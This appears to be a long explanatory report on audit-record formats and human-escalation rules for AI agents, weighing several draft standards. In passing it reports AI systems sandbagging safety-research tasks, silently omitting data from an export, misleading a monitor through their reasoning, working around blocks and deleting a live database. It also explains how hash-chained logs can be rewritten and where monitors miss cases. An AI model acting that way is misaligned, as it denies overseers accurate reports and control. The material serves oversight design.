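OpenAI measured the effect by giving Astra coding tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that each looked like either safety research or research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16 percent in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Even so, if Astra had openly refused, the researchers could have looked for another way to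 do the work.

In one case, a researcher asked for an export of data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. An action log of the export could show a valid command, a new file and no errors. Software can log the omission only if someone has specified what the file should contain.

The online retailer could have the same problem if its refund agent began closing difficult requests with the note "order not found". Every entry would look routine, so someone would have to check a random sample of closed requests against the order records.

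## Draft record formats for AI agents

The companies in these incidents relied on chat histories, hosting records and test transcripts to work out what their agents had done, and each of these sources had a different format. Several companies and researchers have proposed common formats for agents' records, mostly as Internet-Drafts. Some are detailed enough to build software from, but the IETF has not endorsed any of the agent formats below.

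### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

An input-output log of the television refund would contain the customer's message, the photograph and the $1,840 payment. That may be enough for a program that does the whole job itself, but an agent also calls tools, passes work to other agents and acts with permissions delegated to it.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Each company's log may show a valid request and a valid answer. The user can't tell which company to ask for a refund unless the records connect the user's request to what each agent passed on.

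A similar problem arises when an agent uses someone else's credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a working token, so the hosting company's record of the request would look authorised. An investigator also needs to know who issued the token, for what purpose, and whether the agent was supposed to have it.

Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. They propose four types of record, linked by a shared identifier:

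- interaction records, for what the user asked, approved or refused
- delegation records, for who gave authority to whom, and within what limits
- authorisation transition records, for each change in permissions, such as an approval or an expiry
- action records, made at the point where an action took effect

The draft's sample records happen to show why permissions need their own history. If they are read as a single run, an agent adds an event to a calendar at 10:00, gives a second agent permission to send email at 10:01, and gets the user's permission to write to the calendar only at 10:02. No record shows that the first agent had permission to send email. These are probably mistakes in the illustration, but an auditor could find the same faults in a real run. A log of inputs and outputs would not reveal them, because it would show only a new calendar event.

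### The fields of the Agent Audit Trail

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies individual fields. Sharif's company is CyberSecAI Ltd, and version 01 of the draft dates from 19 August. Every record must have twelve fields:

| Purpose | Mandatory fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record | Record ID, session ID |
| Place it in time | Timestamp; whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action |
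| Identify the agent | Agent ID, agent version, trust level (how well others have verified the agent's identity) |
| Describe the event | Action type, details, outcome |
| Link it to the previous record | ID and hash of the previous record |

The seven action types are tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle event (such as the start of a session). The outcome is success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated.

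The field for the language model's name is optional. If the retailer switched release 4.2 of its refund agent to another model without changing the release number, the mandatory fields would not show the switch.

The format has no clear place to record a human's approval. An escalation record must include the reason and the recipient, but it has no field for the answer. A separate optional field, "human_override", seems meant for people who change or stop the agent's planned action. M. Okafor approved the amount the agent proposed, so the retailer would have to log her answer some other way, perhaps as a response from its approval software. Two companies could easily record the same approval differently, which defeats much of the purpose of a common format.

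### Recording a decision before the action

A record written after an action cannot show that anything checked the action beforehand. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, had no rule about this timing. Version 01 adds one, following feedback from people who had built software on the first version. If a decision is "denied" or "escalated", the software must write the record before the action could run. The same applies when the software refuses a delegation.

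For high-risk systems under Annex III of the AI Act, the software must also write a record before any action that moves money, changes data in another system or delegates work, and then a second record with the result. Retail refunds are not in Annex III, so this stricter rule would not cover the refund agent's payments.

The general rule covers only the action types "decision" and "delegation", not "escalation" or "tool call". So a developer who logs the request to M. Okafor under "escalation" could write the record an hour after the payment and still conform, provided the record is labelled as written afterwards.

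The software also supplies that label. A false label breaks the draft's rules, but nobody can detect it from the log alone. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a timestamp from an outside source that puts the approval before the payment service's record of the payment.

*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026), written for the company Keel API, covers only the decision to allow, deny or challenge an action. A draft on "action capsules" in the IETF's archive covers what the agent then did, including cases where something stopped it. An auditor needs both kinds of record to check which permitted actions the agent completed and whether it completed any without permission.

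### A hash chain for one refund

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first one's. In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the one before. Sharif's draft uses the SHA-256 function, whose fingerprints are 64 characters long when written out. The shorter ones here are invented:

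| Record | Content | Previous record's fingerprint | This record's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:05:20, the agent asks M. Okafor to approve 1,840 dollars | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:06:50, M. Okafor approves 1,840 dollars | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | 14:07:22, the payment service confirms 1,840 dollars | b90a | 52d7 |

The records don't contain the last column. Anyone who checks the chain calculates it.

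Suppose a manager later changes record 2 to show that M. Okafor approved only 840 dollars, which would make the payment look unauthorised. The fingerprint of record 2 is now e3f8, but record 3 still contains b90a, so a checker can tell that somebody altered the log. Under Sharif's rules, the software reports the break at record 3, so an investigator has to know to check the record before it as well.

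The manager can repair the chain if the retailer holds the whole log. She puts e3f8 into record 3, which changes that record's own fingerprint to 4b66, and does the same for every later record. The altered chain then passes every check. Sharif estimates that each record takes about 0.11 milliseconds to compute, so rewriting a day's log of 10,000 records would take about a second.

A digital signature makes this harder only if the manager cannot use the signing key. In Sharif's draft, the agent's own key normally signs the records, and the retailer runs the agent, so the retailer could re-sign altered records in one or two milliseconds each. The signature still protects the log against outsiders, such as a storage company. Under AGTP-LOG, a draft published through the IETF (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them. This also prevents the retailer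 from forging entries, but only if another company runs the platform.

Outside timestamps can limit how much of its log the retailer can secretly rewrite. A timestamping authority receives a fingerprint, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the records. If the retailer had the fingerprint 52d7 stamped at 15:00 on 3 March, it could not later get a stamp with that time for 4b66. Each stamp covers all the earlier records in the chain, so a retailer that gets one every hour can secretly rewrite only what it has logged since the last stamp. But it could prepare two versions within the hour, have both stamped, and later produce whichever suits it. An append-only log that gives every reader the same history prevents this, provided the retailer has to register its records there.

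An independent recorder adds a second account of the event. Sharif recommends one at the three higher trust levels and argues that such a recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. But the draft only requires the recorder to be independent of the agent, and in its example the recorder is a gateway owned by the same company as the agent. That gateway would help against an agent that tampers with its own log, but not against a company that wants to hide something. The retailer's payment service is a better check because it is a separate company that keeps records for its own purposes.

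### What no chain can prove

A chain can be intact and still be missing records. If the software never writes a record for a refund, the next record links to the last one it did write. An operator could also easily delete the last few records in a chain and blame a crash, because Sharif recommends a closing record for each session but allows for sessions that crash without one. An outside stamp on the missing records would expose the deletion.

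An entry can also be false when it is written. If a bug writes "M. Okafor approves" when she has not answered, the chain will preserve the error.

The June version of *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) described the receipts as records of what an agent "did". The August version covers what an agent "was recorded as doing". Toraman, of the company NordenSoft, seems to have recognised between versions that an action and its record can differ.

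An auditor needs a count from another source to test whether a log is complete. If the payment service lists 412 refunds for the day and the agent's log lists 411, the log is missing one, however good the chain is. EU trading firms already have to reconcile their logs with outside records. This check works less well for refunds the agent refused, because the payment service has no record of them.

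### Four other approaches

Kühlewind and Birkholz have the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep an independent record of their own part, and an auditor compares the records. They state that this cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude. It also provides evidence only afterwards and doesn't prevent any actions. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists a working group on the subject as forming, with Kühlewind among its proponents. If the group adopted the draft, the text would belong to the group and would need broad agreement to advance.

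SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture, published as RFC 9943, in which organisations register signed statements in an append-only log and get receipts. The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, written by Emirdag (2026) on behalf of VERIDIC Inc., applies it to agents. It requires each "material action" to produce exactly one record. Material actions include moving money, making a contract, accessing regulated data, making decisions that affect a person's rights, and making changes that are hard to undo. Most of the dangerous agent actions discussed earlier would qualify.

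The operator signs each record and sends it to a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. This independence requirement is stronger than Sharif's. The custodian checks that the record follows the previous one and returns a signed receipt. Records also carry consecutive numbers, so the custodian rejects number 19 if it arrives straight after number 17.

Emirdag argues that such gaps reveal suppressed records even if an attacker controls the recording software. This is true only if the software numbered the record before it was suppressed. If the software skips a refund entirely, the refund never gets a number and the sequence has no gap. The draft does acknowledge that an operator and a custodian could collude to fabricate or suppress evidence.

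*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) instead defines a format that keeps the whole conversation, including messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the model provides. The format suits coding agents especially well because it can also record which files and lines an agent wrote. The draft warns that a valid signature does not make a record truthful and that an agent in charge of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Slides of the same title (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2025) make a stronger claim, promising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

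The draft also requires software to sign the record only when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. Some of the test runs in which Anthropic's models entered real systems lasted more than a day. Without checkpoints, the record of such a run would be unsigned until the end, and anyone with access could alter it before then.

No group has yet agreed to take on the draft. According to minutes from the IETF's 126th meeting, it was presented as a possible extension of vCon, a format for recorded conversations such as customer service calls. One participant suggested adding agent sessions to the vCon group's remit once the group had met its current milestones.

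OpenTelemetry is an open-source project, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, that many developers use to monitor software. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the tools called, and link the steps of a run through a trace identifier. The project still classed these conventions as in development in 2025. They are mainly for debugging and monitoring, so they contain no hash chain, and by default the software does not capture prompts and answers. Teams also often keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find slow services but can leave no record of a particular customer's refund.

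The two kinds of record can still share identifiers. Emirdag's format has an optional field for an OpenTelemetry trace ID, and Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest extending existing trace formats to carry identity, delegation and permissions. An investigator could then move from an audit record to the engineers' more detailed trace, if it still exists.

| Proposal | Affiliations | Status | Treatment of content |
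|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | CyberSecAI Ltd | Individual draft, valid until 19 February 2027 | Hashes only |
| Audit architecture (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | Ericsson, Fraunhofer SIT | Individual draft, valid until 11 March 2027 | Can register a hash and keep the content elsewhere |
| Conversation records (Birkholz and colleagues) | None listed in the draft | Draft of 31 August 2026, seeking a working group | Full conversation |
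| SCITT profile (Emirdag) | VERIDIC Inc. | Individual draft, stated expiry 15 October 2026 | Hashes and optional summaries |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | In development in 2025 | Prompts and answers off by default |

### The Agent Audit Trail's legal claims

Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail as a way to comply with the AI Act, but several of the draft's statements about the law and related standards are wrong:

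| Statement in the draft | Actual position |
|---|---|
| The Act applies in full from 2 August 2026 | An amendment in force since July had postponed the logging duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications | Article 12(2) sets out what the logs are for, and companies may comply without following a standard |
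| Article 12 sets the six-month minimum for keeping logs | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| Article 12(1) requires a record of each period of use | Article 12(3) does, and only for remote biometric identification |
| Article 12(4) concerns credit institutions | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph |
| ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI life cycle processes | It covers AI system logging |

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act included the sentence about recognised standards, but lawmakers removed it before adoption, which may explain the error. The draft also matches the "reference database" in the biometric rule to the agent's ID, version and model, but none of those fields identifies the database that a biometric system searches.

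These mistakes make the draft's compliance checklist unsafe to use, though they don't weaken the hash chain. A company could tick every item and still not know which events its system has to log. Following the draft also wouldn't give the company a presumption of conformity, because the draft is neither a harmonised standard nor a common specification adopted by the European Commission.

Emirdag is more cautious and says that the profile's legal mappings are illustrative and are not claims of compliance. Even so, the profile describes Article 12 as concerning "tamper-resistant logging", although the article does not require tamper resistance. Birkholz and colleagues correctly describe ISO/IEC 24970 as a logging standard.

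### Storing hashes instead of content

Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records. The refund record would contain a hash of the customer's photograph, and the retailer could keep the photograph in a separate system with tighter access. If the retailer later produces a photograph, anyone can use the hash to check whether it is the one the agent received. But if the retailer has deleted the original, no one can tell from the hash whether the screen was cracked.

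The draft also stores the instructions an agent sends to a tool as a hash. A record of the PocketOS deletion might name the tool and the time but identify the deleted volume only by a hash. An approval record with the same gap would not show what the person approved. Anthropic's researchers could rerun their models only because they had the models' complete inputs.

Hashing also does little to protect short or predictable data, because a person can guess the data and check each guess against the hash. Sharif states that nobody can reverse a fingerprint of the full content to recover the data, which is reasonable for a long message. But suppose an employee with access to the log knows everything in a payment instruction except the amount. If the limit is 5,000 dollars, there are 500,000 possible amounts in cents. An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in about a second and find the one that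 matches.

Emirdag's draft carries more of this risk because it hashes individual fields that the operator has removed. If a receipt showed the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit card number, one million combinations would remain for the missing digits, and the card's built-in check digit would rule out nine in ten. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing would prevent anyone from guessing the digits this way, as long as the operator stored that value separately from the log.

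A random value would also make deletion easier. Under the GDPR, people can sometimes require a company to erase their data. If the retailer destroyed both the photograph and its random value, the remaining hash would reveal practically nothing about the photograph. The retailer could leave the audit record unchanged, so the chain would stay intact.

Sharif instead replaces the whole record with a "tombstone", a marker that keeps the record's ID, time and place in the chain and gives the reason for deletion. The marker also holds the original record's hash, so a checker can accept the broken link. The idea is sensible, but under the current rules an honest deletion would fail the signature check, because the marker keeps the old signature, which no longer matches its contents. The marker's event type, "record_deleted", is also missing from the draft's list of permitted events.

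A marker could be misused too. The retailer might delete an embarrassing record, cite the GDPR, and leave a chain that still passes verification. The marker would at least show that a record had existed. It should also record who authorised the deletion and refer to the customer's request, which an auditor could ask to see.

In Emirdag's draft, the custodian can never delete an admitted record, yet the draft leaves erasure to the custodian without saying how it should work. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer a better division, in which the permanent log can hold only a hash and the conversation stays in a store that permits deletion. Even then, the log reveals that an interaction took place and when. The shared identifier can also let outsiders follow one user's activity across several services, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing or encrypting it where the services do not need it.

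For the retailer, a reasonable compromise would be to keep the amount, order number and exact action in readable form, and to store the photograph and messages separately, with tighter access, until the dispute period ends. The log alone would then be enough to answer most questions, and images of a customer's home would be kept only in the restricted storage.

### Logging the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act. Birkholz and colleagues give this reasoning its own entry type, while Sharif and Emirdag allow only a hash of it in the record. The hash is of little use unless someone also keeps the text. Some AI companies supply the reasoning only in encrypted form, so an operator may store it for years without being able to read it.

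An agent's reasoning may be readable and still not explain its action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the other cases, a log would contain a plausible argument that omitted the hint.

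These questions were artificial and the models tested are now old, but two of the cases from 2026 support the same conclusion. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor that read it, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually showed no obvious decision to do worse work. The reasoning of Anthropic's internal research model, by contrast, probably revealed the harm.

The reasoning is therefore worth keeping as a lead for investigators, in a field labelled as the model's own statement. If the refund agent wrote that the photograph showed a cracked screen, a reviewer could check that claim against the photograph. If it wrote that a supervisor had approved the payment, the reviewer should look for the supervisor's own record.

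An agent's reasoning often repeats the customer's message, so it needs the same protection. Slides from the IETF's vCon group describe removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keeping the rest of the conversation. This works best if the facts needed to reconstruct the action, such as the command, the permission and the result, are in other entries.

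## Draft rules for when an AI agent must stop and ask

A record format can preserve a supervisor's approval, but it doesn't make the agent ask for it. Several draft standards and one national framework try to specify when an agent must stop, whom it must ask and what it does if nobody answers. Any such rule has to weigh the burden of a review against the loss it may prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

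Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews the action first, the company pays c and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, for a total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. The agent should therefore escalate when:

p × L × d > c

Suppose the refund agent gets 2 percent of refunds wrong, a supervisor catches 70 percent of the errors, and each review costs 8 dollars.

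| Refund | p × L × d | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 2.80 dollars | No |
| 1,840 dollars | 25.76 dollars | Yes |
| 5,000 dollars | 70 dollars | Yes |

The break-even refund is about 571 dollars. The retailer's threshold of 1,000 dollars would be right if a review cost 14 dollars, or if the agent made mistakes in only about 1.1 percent of cases.

The formula extends a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow developed for character recognition in papers published in 1957 and 1970. A machine reading a smudged digit can either name it or "reject" it, usually so that a person can look. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects the digit when its chance of error exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error, or p > c / L. This is the escalation formula with d equal to 1, which assumes that the reviewer catches every error. For a 5,000-dollar refund, a perfect reviewer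 is worth consulting when the chance of error is above 0.16 percent, and one who catches 70 percent of errors is worth consulting when it is above 0.23 percent.

In practice, d, the share of errors the supervisor catches, falls as requests pile up, as it did among Anthropic's testers. If a tired supervisor caught only 10 percent of errors, the break-even refund would rise to $4,000. A lower threshold sends her more requests, which makes each review less useful. Before changing the threshold, the retailer would need to estimate d at the new workload.

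### Where the formula fails

The agent's own confidence can supply the value of p in the formula if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it is wrong in about 2 percent of the cases where it reports a 2 percent chance of error. But suppose a forged photograph leads the agent to put the chance of error at 0.1 percent for a 5,000-dollar claim. The formula then gives 3.50 dollars, so the agent pays without asking. If 10 percent of such claims are false, the correct figure is 350 dollars.

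The probability of a rare disaster is hard to estimate, even honestly. If deleting the wrong database would cost 10 million dollars, the same 8-dollar review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds about one in 875,000. After 10,000 deletions without an accident, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is more than 260 times that threshold. Average costs are also an inadequate guide for a company that the first accident would bankrupt.

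The company that sets L may leave out other people's losses, and some losses have no price. Wrongly refusing a 20-dollar refund costs the customer 20 dollars and saves the retailer the same amount, so a retailer that counted only its own losses would never escalate a refusal. It could add the customer's loss, but there is no comparable figure for a wrongful arrest after a false face match. Laws such as California's SB 1120 make the calculation unnecessary by requiring a qualified person to make the decision, regardless of what the review costs.

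The formula also scores each action separately. With the error rates above, a 20-dollar refusal scores 28 cents, even if a faulty update is causing 10,000 such refusals.

A fixed trigger replaces these estimates with a condition that software can observe, such as a refund above 1,000 dollars, a payment to a bank account added that day, any deletion of live data, or a fifth refund to the same card. An outsider can test it before the agent goes into service. But it will stop many harmless actions and miss harmful ones that nobody listed. People can also evade it. For example, a customer could split an 1,800-dollar claim into two of 900 dollars, so the limit should apply to the total for each order and customer.

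### The Human Escalation Mechanism's triggers

Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a much longer list of triggers. Sato works for MyAuberge K.K., whose hotel booking system supplies one of the examples. Version 05 of the Internet-Draft, dated 30 June, relies on version 04 for many details. Sato explains in version 07, from September, that sections missing from version 05 had to be restored.

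The draft puts a controller between the agent and the systems it acts on. Neither the agent nor the application can switch the controller off. Ten classes of trigger make it involve a person:

| Class | Trigger | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A policy reserves the action for a person | Policy software |
| 2 | The agent says it needs human judgment | The agent |
| 3 | A monitored value, state or pattern of events reaches a set threshold | The controller |
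| 4 | The agent's overall task is suspended, failed or abandoned | A service that tracks tasks |
| 5 | Two jurisdictions' laws conflict | The controller |
| 6 | Evidence of an "absolute harm" | Left open |
| 7 | Evidence of illegal activity, such as money laundering | Left open |
| 8 | The task would cost more than the remaining computing budget | The controller |
| 9 | The agent has used most of its budget, by default 80 percent | The controller |
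| 10 | The agent has used its whole budget | The controller |

For classes 6 to 10, the controller must not wait for the agent to express doubt. Sato argues that a model may be badly calibrated or in an unfamiliar situation, or that someone may have prompted or trained it to hide uncertainty. These are good reasons to use fixed triggers, and they apply equally to the forged photograph.

When a fixed trigger applies but the agent reported no uncertainty, the controller logs a "discrepancy". Over time, these entries could show which agents are overconfident, with almost no extra overhead. The draft does not say how many discrepancies should prompt an investigation.

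The principle is harder to apply to classes 6 and 7. A counter can show that a budget has run out, but finding evidence of money laundering requires interpreting documents. The draft defines three grades of confidence for illegal activity (suspicious, probable and evident) and lets the developer decide how to assign them. If the developer has the agent assign them, the trigger again depends on the agent's judgment.

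Version 05 adds three fields (medicine, aviation and nuclear power) in which a person must approve every action in a listed category. Operators can add fields but cannot remove these. Aviation includes crew scheduling, so an agent would need approval from the most senior group of approvers, with a written reason, to swap two flight attendants. Payments, hiring and credit are not on the fixed list. A list of whole fields can therefore require approval for trivial actions and omit serious ones.

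### While the agent waits

Once a trigger blocks the agent, the session enters a pending state. The agent may still read information and plan, but the controller rejects every change it tries to make, even one that policy would normally allow. This prevents the agent from working around the block while a person considers the question, as Claude Mythos 5 often tried to do when researchers blocked an action.

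How much work stops while an agent waits for an answer depends on how the operator divides the work into sessions. If the retailer gives each order its own session, only the television refund waits for M. Okafor. If one session handles every order, all refunds could be held up while she is at lunch. An attacker could exploit this by provoking escalations, so the draft requires a limit on how often an agent can request them.

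The controller contacts people in a fixed order. Each person has at least 60 seconds to answer, and the next person must get the request within 30 seconds of the previous person's deadline. If the controller cannot deliver a message, it contacts the next person immediately. These times suit purchases and bookings but not driving.

The person can answer in six ways. For the television refund, they would mean roughly this:

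| Decision | Result |
|---|---|
| Approve | The agent pays 1,840 dollars if the policy software also permits it |
| Approve with constraints | The agent pays, but only to the original card |
| Redirect | The agent sends a replacement television instead |
| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authority to act in it |
| Defer | The supervisor gets more time, once |
| Approve with payment | Not available here, because it only adds computing budget |

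Each person signs the decision with a private key, so an agent cannot approve its own request unless it obtains that key. An approval also cannot override a policy that forbids the action.

The general list has no option to simply refuse. Version 05 allows a refusal when the controller asks for clarification or confirmation, but otherwise a supervisor who thinks the claim is false would have to propose another action or end the session. Ending the session requires a written safety reason, which an ordinary approval does not. A few words would do, since the controller does not judge the quality of the reason, but the extra step still gives a tired reviewer a small incentive to approve. A safety standard should make stopping at least as easy as continuing.

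### Detecting approval fatigue

In one of the draft's examples, a purchasing agent generates 47 confirmation requests in 90 minutes. After the 40th approval, the controller detects that the approver's decision time has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3 seconds. The controller then blocks further approvals, gives the reason, and enforces a 30-minute rest.

The controller bases this on a "Human Readiness Score" from 0 to 1. It enforces a rest if the score is below 0.40 and the approver shows at least one other sign of fatigue, such as three consecutive approvals in under ten seconds each. The table applies the default weights to the example, assuming an eight-hour session limit and no signs of emotional strain. The written-reasons component gets the full score because the draft does not recommend written reasons for ordinary approvals, so the approver has not skipped any.

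| Component | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of decisions | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of decisions | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommended reasons supplied | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Length of session | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Signs of emotional strain | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

On these assumptions, the controller would let the approver continue. With a 90-minute session limit, the total would drop to 0.35 and the controller would step in, even though the approver behaved the same way.

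A rule against deliberate attacks causes another problem. If more than 40 percent of the requests behind a low score came from one agent session in the last 15 minutes, the controller must raise an alert instead of making the approver rest. In the example, all the requests come from one agent. If they were evenly spaced and in one session, seven or eight of the last ten would fall within those 15 minutes. The controller would then raise an alert about a possible attack and let the tired approver continue.

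The draft is a proposal by one author, Sato, and cites no study of reviewers to support these thresholds. Seven of its 12 normative references, the documents a developer needs to implement it, are other drafts by Sato. As with claim reviews, a fast decision can be correct. An employer could check the thresholds by planting errors and comparing the number that reviewers catch at different speeds and after different numbers of approvals.

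### CHEQ and confirmation by the receiving service

In *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), a draft that predates Sato's, the service that receives the agent's request decides whether a person must confirm it. Sato, however, describes CHEQ as a protocol in which the agent chooses to ask for confirmation.

Suppose a user tells a travel agent to book a flight, and the agent picks business class by mistake. The booking would proceed as follows:

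1. The agent sends the request to the airline.
2. The airline recognises that the request comes from an AI agent and checks a policy set in advance, such as confirmation for flights over 100 dollars.
3. The airline holds the booking and returns a link to a confirmation server, which the user opens.
4. The user logs in and sees the flight, date and price, as supplied by the airline.
5. If the user accepts, the server signs the confirmation and sends it to the airline, which completes the booking.

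The agent's language model has no part in the confirmation, so it cannot describe a business-class ticket as economy. The signed record also shows exactly what the user approved. A bank could use the same method to collect account numbers from the customer without showing them to the agent.

The airline has to recognise the agent, for example from its access token or network address. An agent using a person's credentials might look like that person and avoid the check. Rosenberg and colleagues also assume that logging in is enough to identify the user, and do not try to verify that a human is present. An agent controlling a browser where the user is already logged in might be able to click "confirm" itself.

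CHEQ sets no deadline for an answer, but a missed reply is fairly safe because the airline books nothing without a confirmation. The draft expired in April 2026 with its detailed protocol sections still to be filled in.

### Oversight that tightens after a failure

Fixed thresholds are the same for a new agent and a reliable one. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a check, run before each action, that can require different levels of oversight. The agent may act alone, prepare a draft for a person to confirm, or wait for a person to authorise the action. The audit record includes the assessed risk, the required level, whether the agent met it, and whether the check came before the action.

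The draft does not cover how to calculate the risk, so two companies could both follow it and treat the same 5,000-dollar refund differently. The record must identify the method used, so the difference would at least be visible.

The draft also offers an optional rule under which one failed check raises the required level immediately, and a sustained run of good results lowers it by one. Zagarella argues that a missed safety problem usually does much more harm than some unnecessary oversight.

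This makes sense for deletions, where a single failure may be disastrous, but less sense for refunds. If an agent had a steady 2 percent error rate and the retailer required 200 clean checks in a row before relaxing oversight, any given run of 200 would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. The agent would stay at the strictest level most of the time for an error rate the retailer may have accepted from the start. After a faulty update, every refund would need a supervisor at once, so the retailer would face the same shortage of reviewers as Waymo did in the power cut.

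### Singapore's approval checkpoints

Singapore has taken a less technical approach. On 22 January 2026, the government launched a governance framework for AI agents developed by its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework guides organisations on limiting risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users.

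IMDA advises organisations to define significant checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It links this advice to automation bias and recommends regular audits of the human oversight. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added case studies, including some on automation bias.

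A summary by the software vendor LatticeFlow AI gives deletion, external communications and payments as examples of irreversible actions. Taken literally, this would require approval for a 15-dollar refund and for every email to a customer. An organisation would have to add its own limits, such as an amount, a type of recipient or a number of messages, before a developer could implement the advice. The recommendation to audit oversight is easier to adopt and would help a company discover whether its approvers were still catching errors.

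### Who should trigger the escalation

An agent can sometimes detect a problem that no outside rule covers. If a customer orders three televisions and then writes "refund the second one", only the agent would detect that the request is ambiguous. It should be able to stop and ask without penalty. In Anthropic's tests, giving the model an explicit way to end a broken task made a large difference. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, and one that asks too often will tire its reviewers.

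An outside rule is the best choice for actions that a company can list in advance and would struggle to undo. Like any approval gate, the rule belongs in the service that carries out the action, as in CHEQ. That service also has the actual amount and recipient.

A monitor, such as a second AI model, can cover actions that nobody listed, but it adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent asks for help in half of all harmful cases and the monitor flags 60 percent. If their errors are independent, the two miss 20 percent of the cases. If the monitor flags every case in which the agent would have asked, they miss 40 percent, the same as the monitor alone. Giving the monitor different evidence, such as the original order record instead of the agent's summary, should reduce the overlap.

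These methods work best together if any of them can stop an action and none can cancel another's stop. The agent could then ask about a 200-dollar refund that the rules allow, but could not use its high confidence to skip approval for a 5,000-dollar refund. The drawback is that the agent would ask more often, so the retailer would have to remove triggers that rarely find a problem. It should be slow to remove a trigger that guards against a rare disaster, because it should expect such a trigger to go years without catching anything.

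### What the agent should do if nobody answers

Sato's draft requires the operator to choose in advance what the controller does when a person doesn't respond. The controller can contact the next person on the list, suspend the work, end the session or approve the action automatically. If nobody on the list answers, it can only suspend the work or end the session. It cannot automatically approve actions that a policy reserves for a person or that the operator has classed as high-value. The second restriction depends on the operator's own classification, so a retailer could avoid it by leaving 5,000-dollar refunds out of the high-value class.

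The right default depends on what happens during the delay and whether a person who answers late can still correct the result:

| Action awaiting an answer | Default on silence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 1,840 dollars | Do not pay; tell the customer and pass the case to the next shift | A day's delay does little harm |
| Deletion of a live database | Keep the data | A late approval can still delete it, but a late refusal cannot bring it back |
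| Use of personal data after consent has expired | Do not use the data | Silence is not consent |
| Disconnecting a server that an attacker seems to control | Disconnect it and keep trying to reach someone | Staff can reconnect it, but the attacker could copy data in the meantime |
| Renewing a website's security certificate an hour before it expires | Renew it for the shortest available period | Customers would lose access to the site |

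For the first three actions, the agent should leave things as they are. For the server and the certificate, doing nothing is more dangerous than acting, so always treating silence as refusal would be a mistake. Sato's draft has no default under which the agent takes a limited protective step and keeps seeking an answer. An operator could instead authorise the agent in advance to disconnect a server without asking, provided the permission covers only that step and the agent reports it immediately.

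A deadline can also pass without anyone knowing whether an action took place. *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026) distinguishes a person's slow reply from a failed action, and requires the software to find out what happened before it tries again. When the refund agent paid for the broken television, its first call to the payment service timed out and it made a second. If the first call had gone through, the customer would have received 3,680 dollars on an approval for 1,840. The agent should have checked the payment service's records before retrying, or given both calls the same reference number so that the service could reject the duplicate.

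## Writing logging and escalation requirements that can be tested

A tester can check whether a payment service rejects duplicate refunds by sending the same reference number twice. There is no such test for "Appropriate logs and human oversight shall be ensured," an invented requirement that resembles many in laws and company policies, because it doesn't specify who must act, which events to log or when a person must decide. A retailer that kept only a debugging log could claim to comply, and nobody could prove otherwise.

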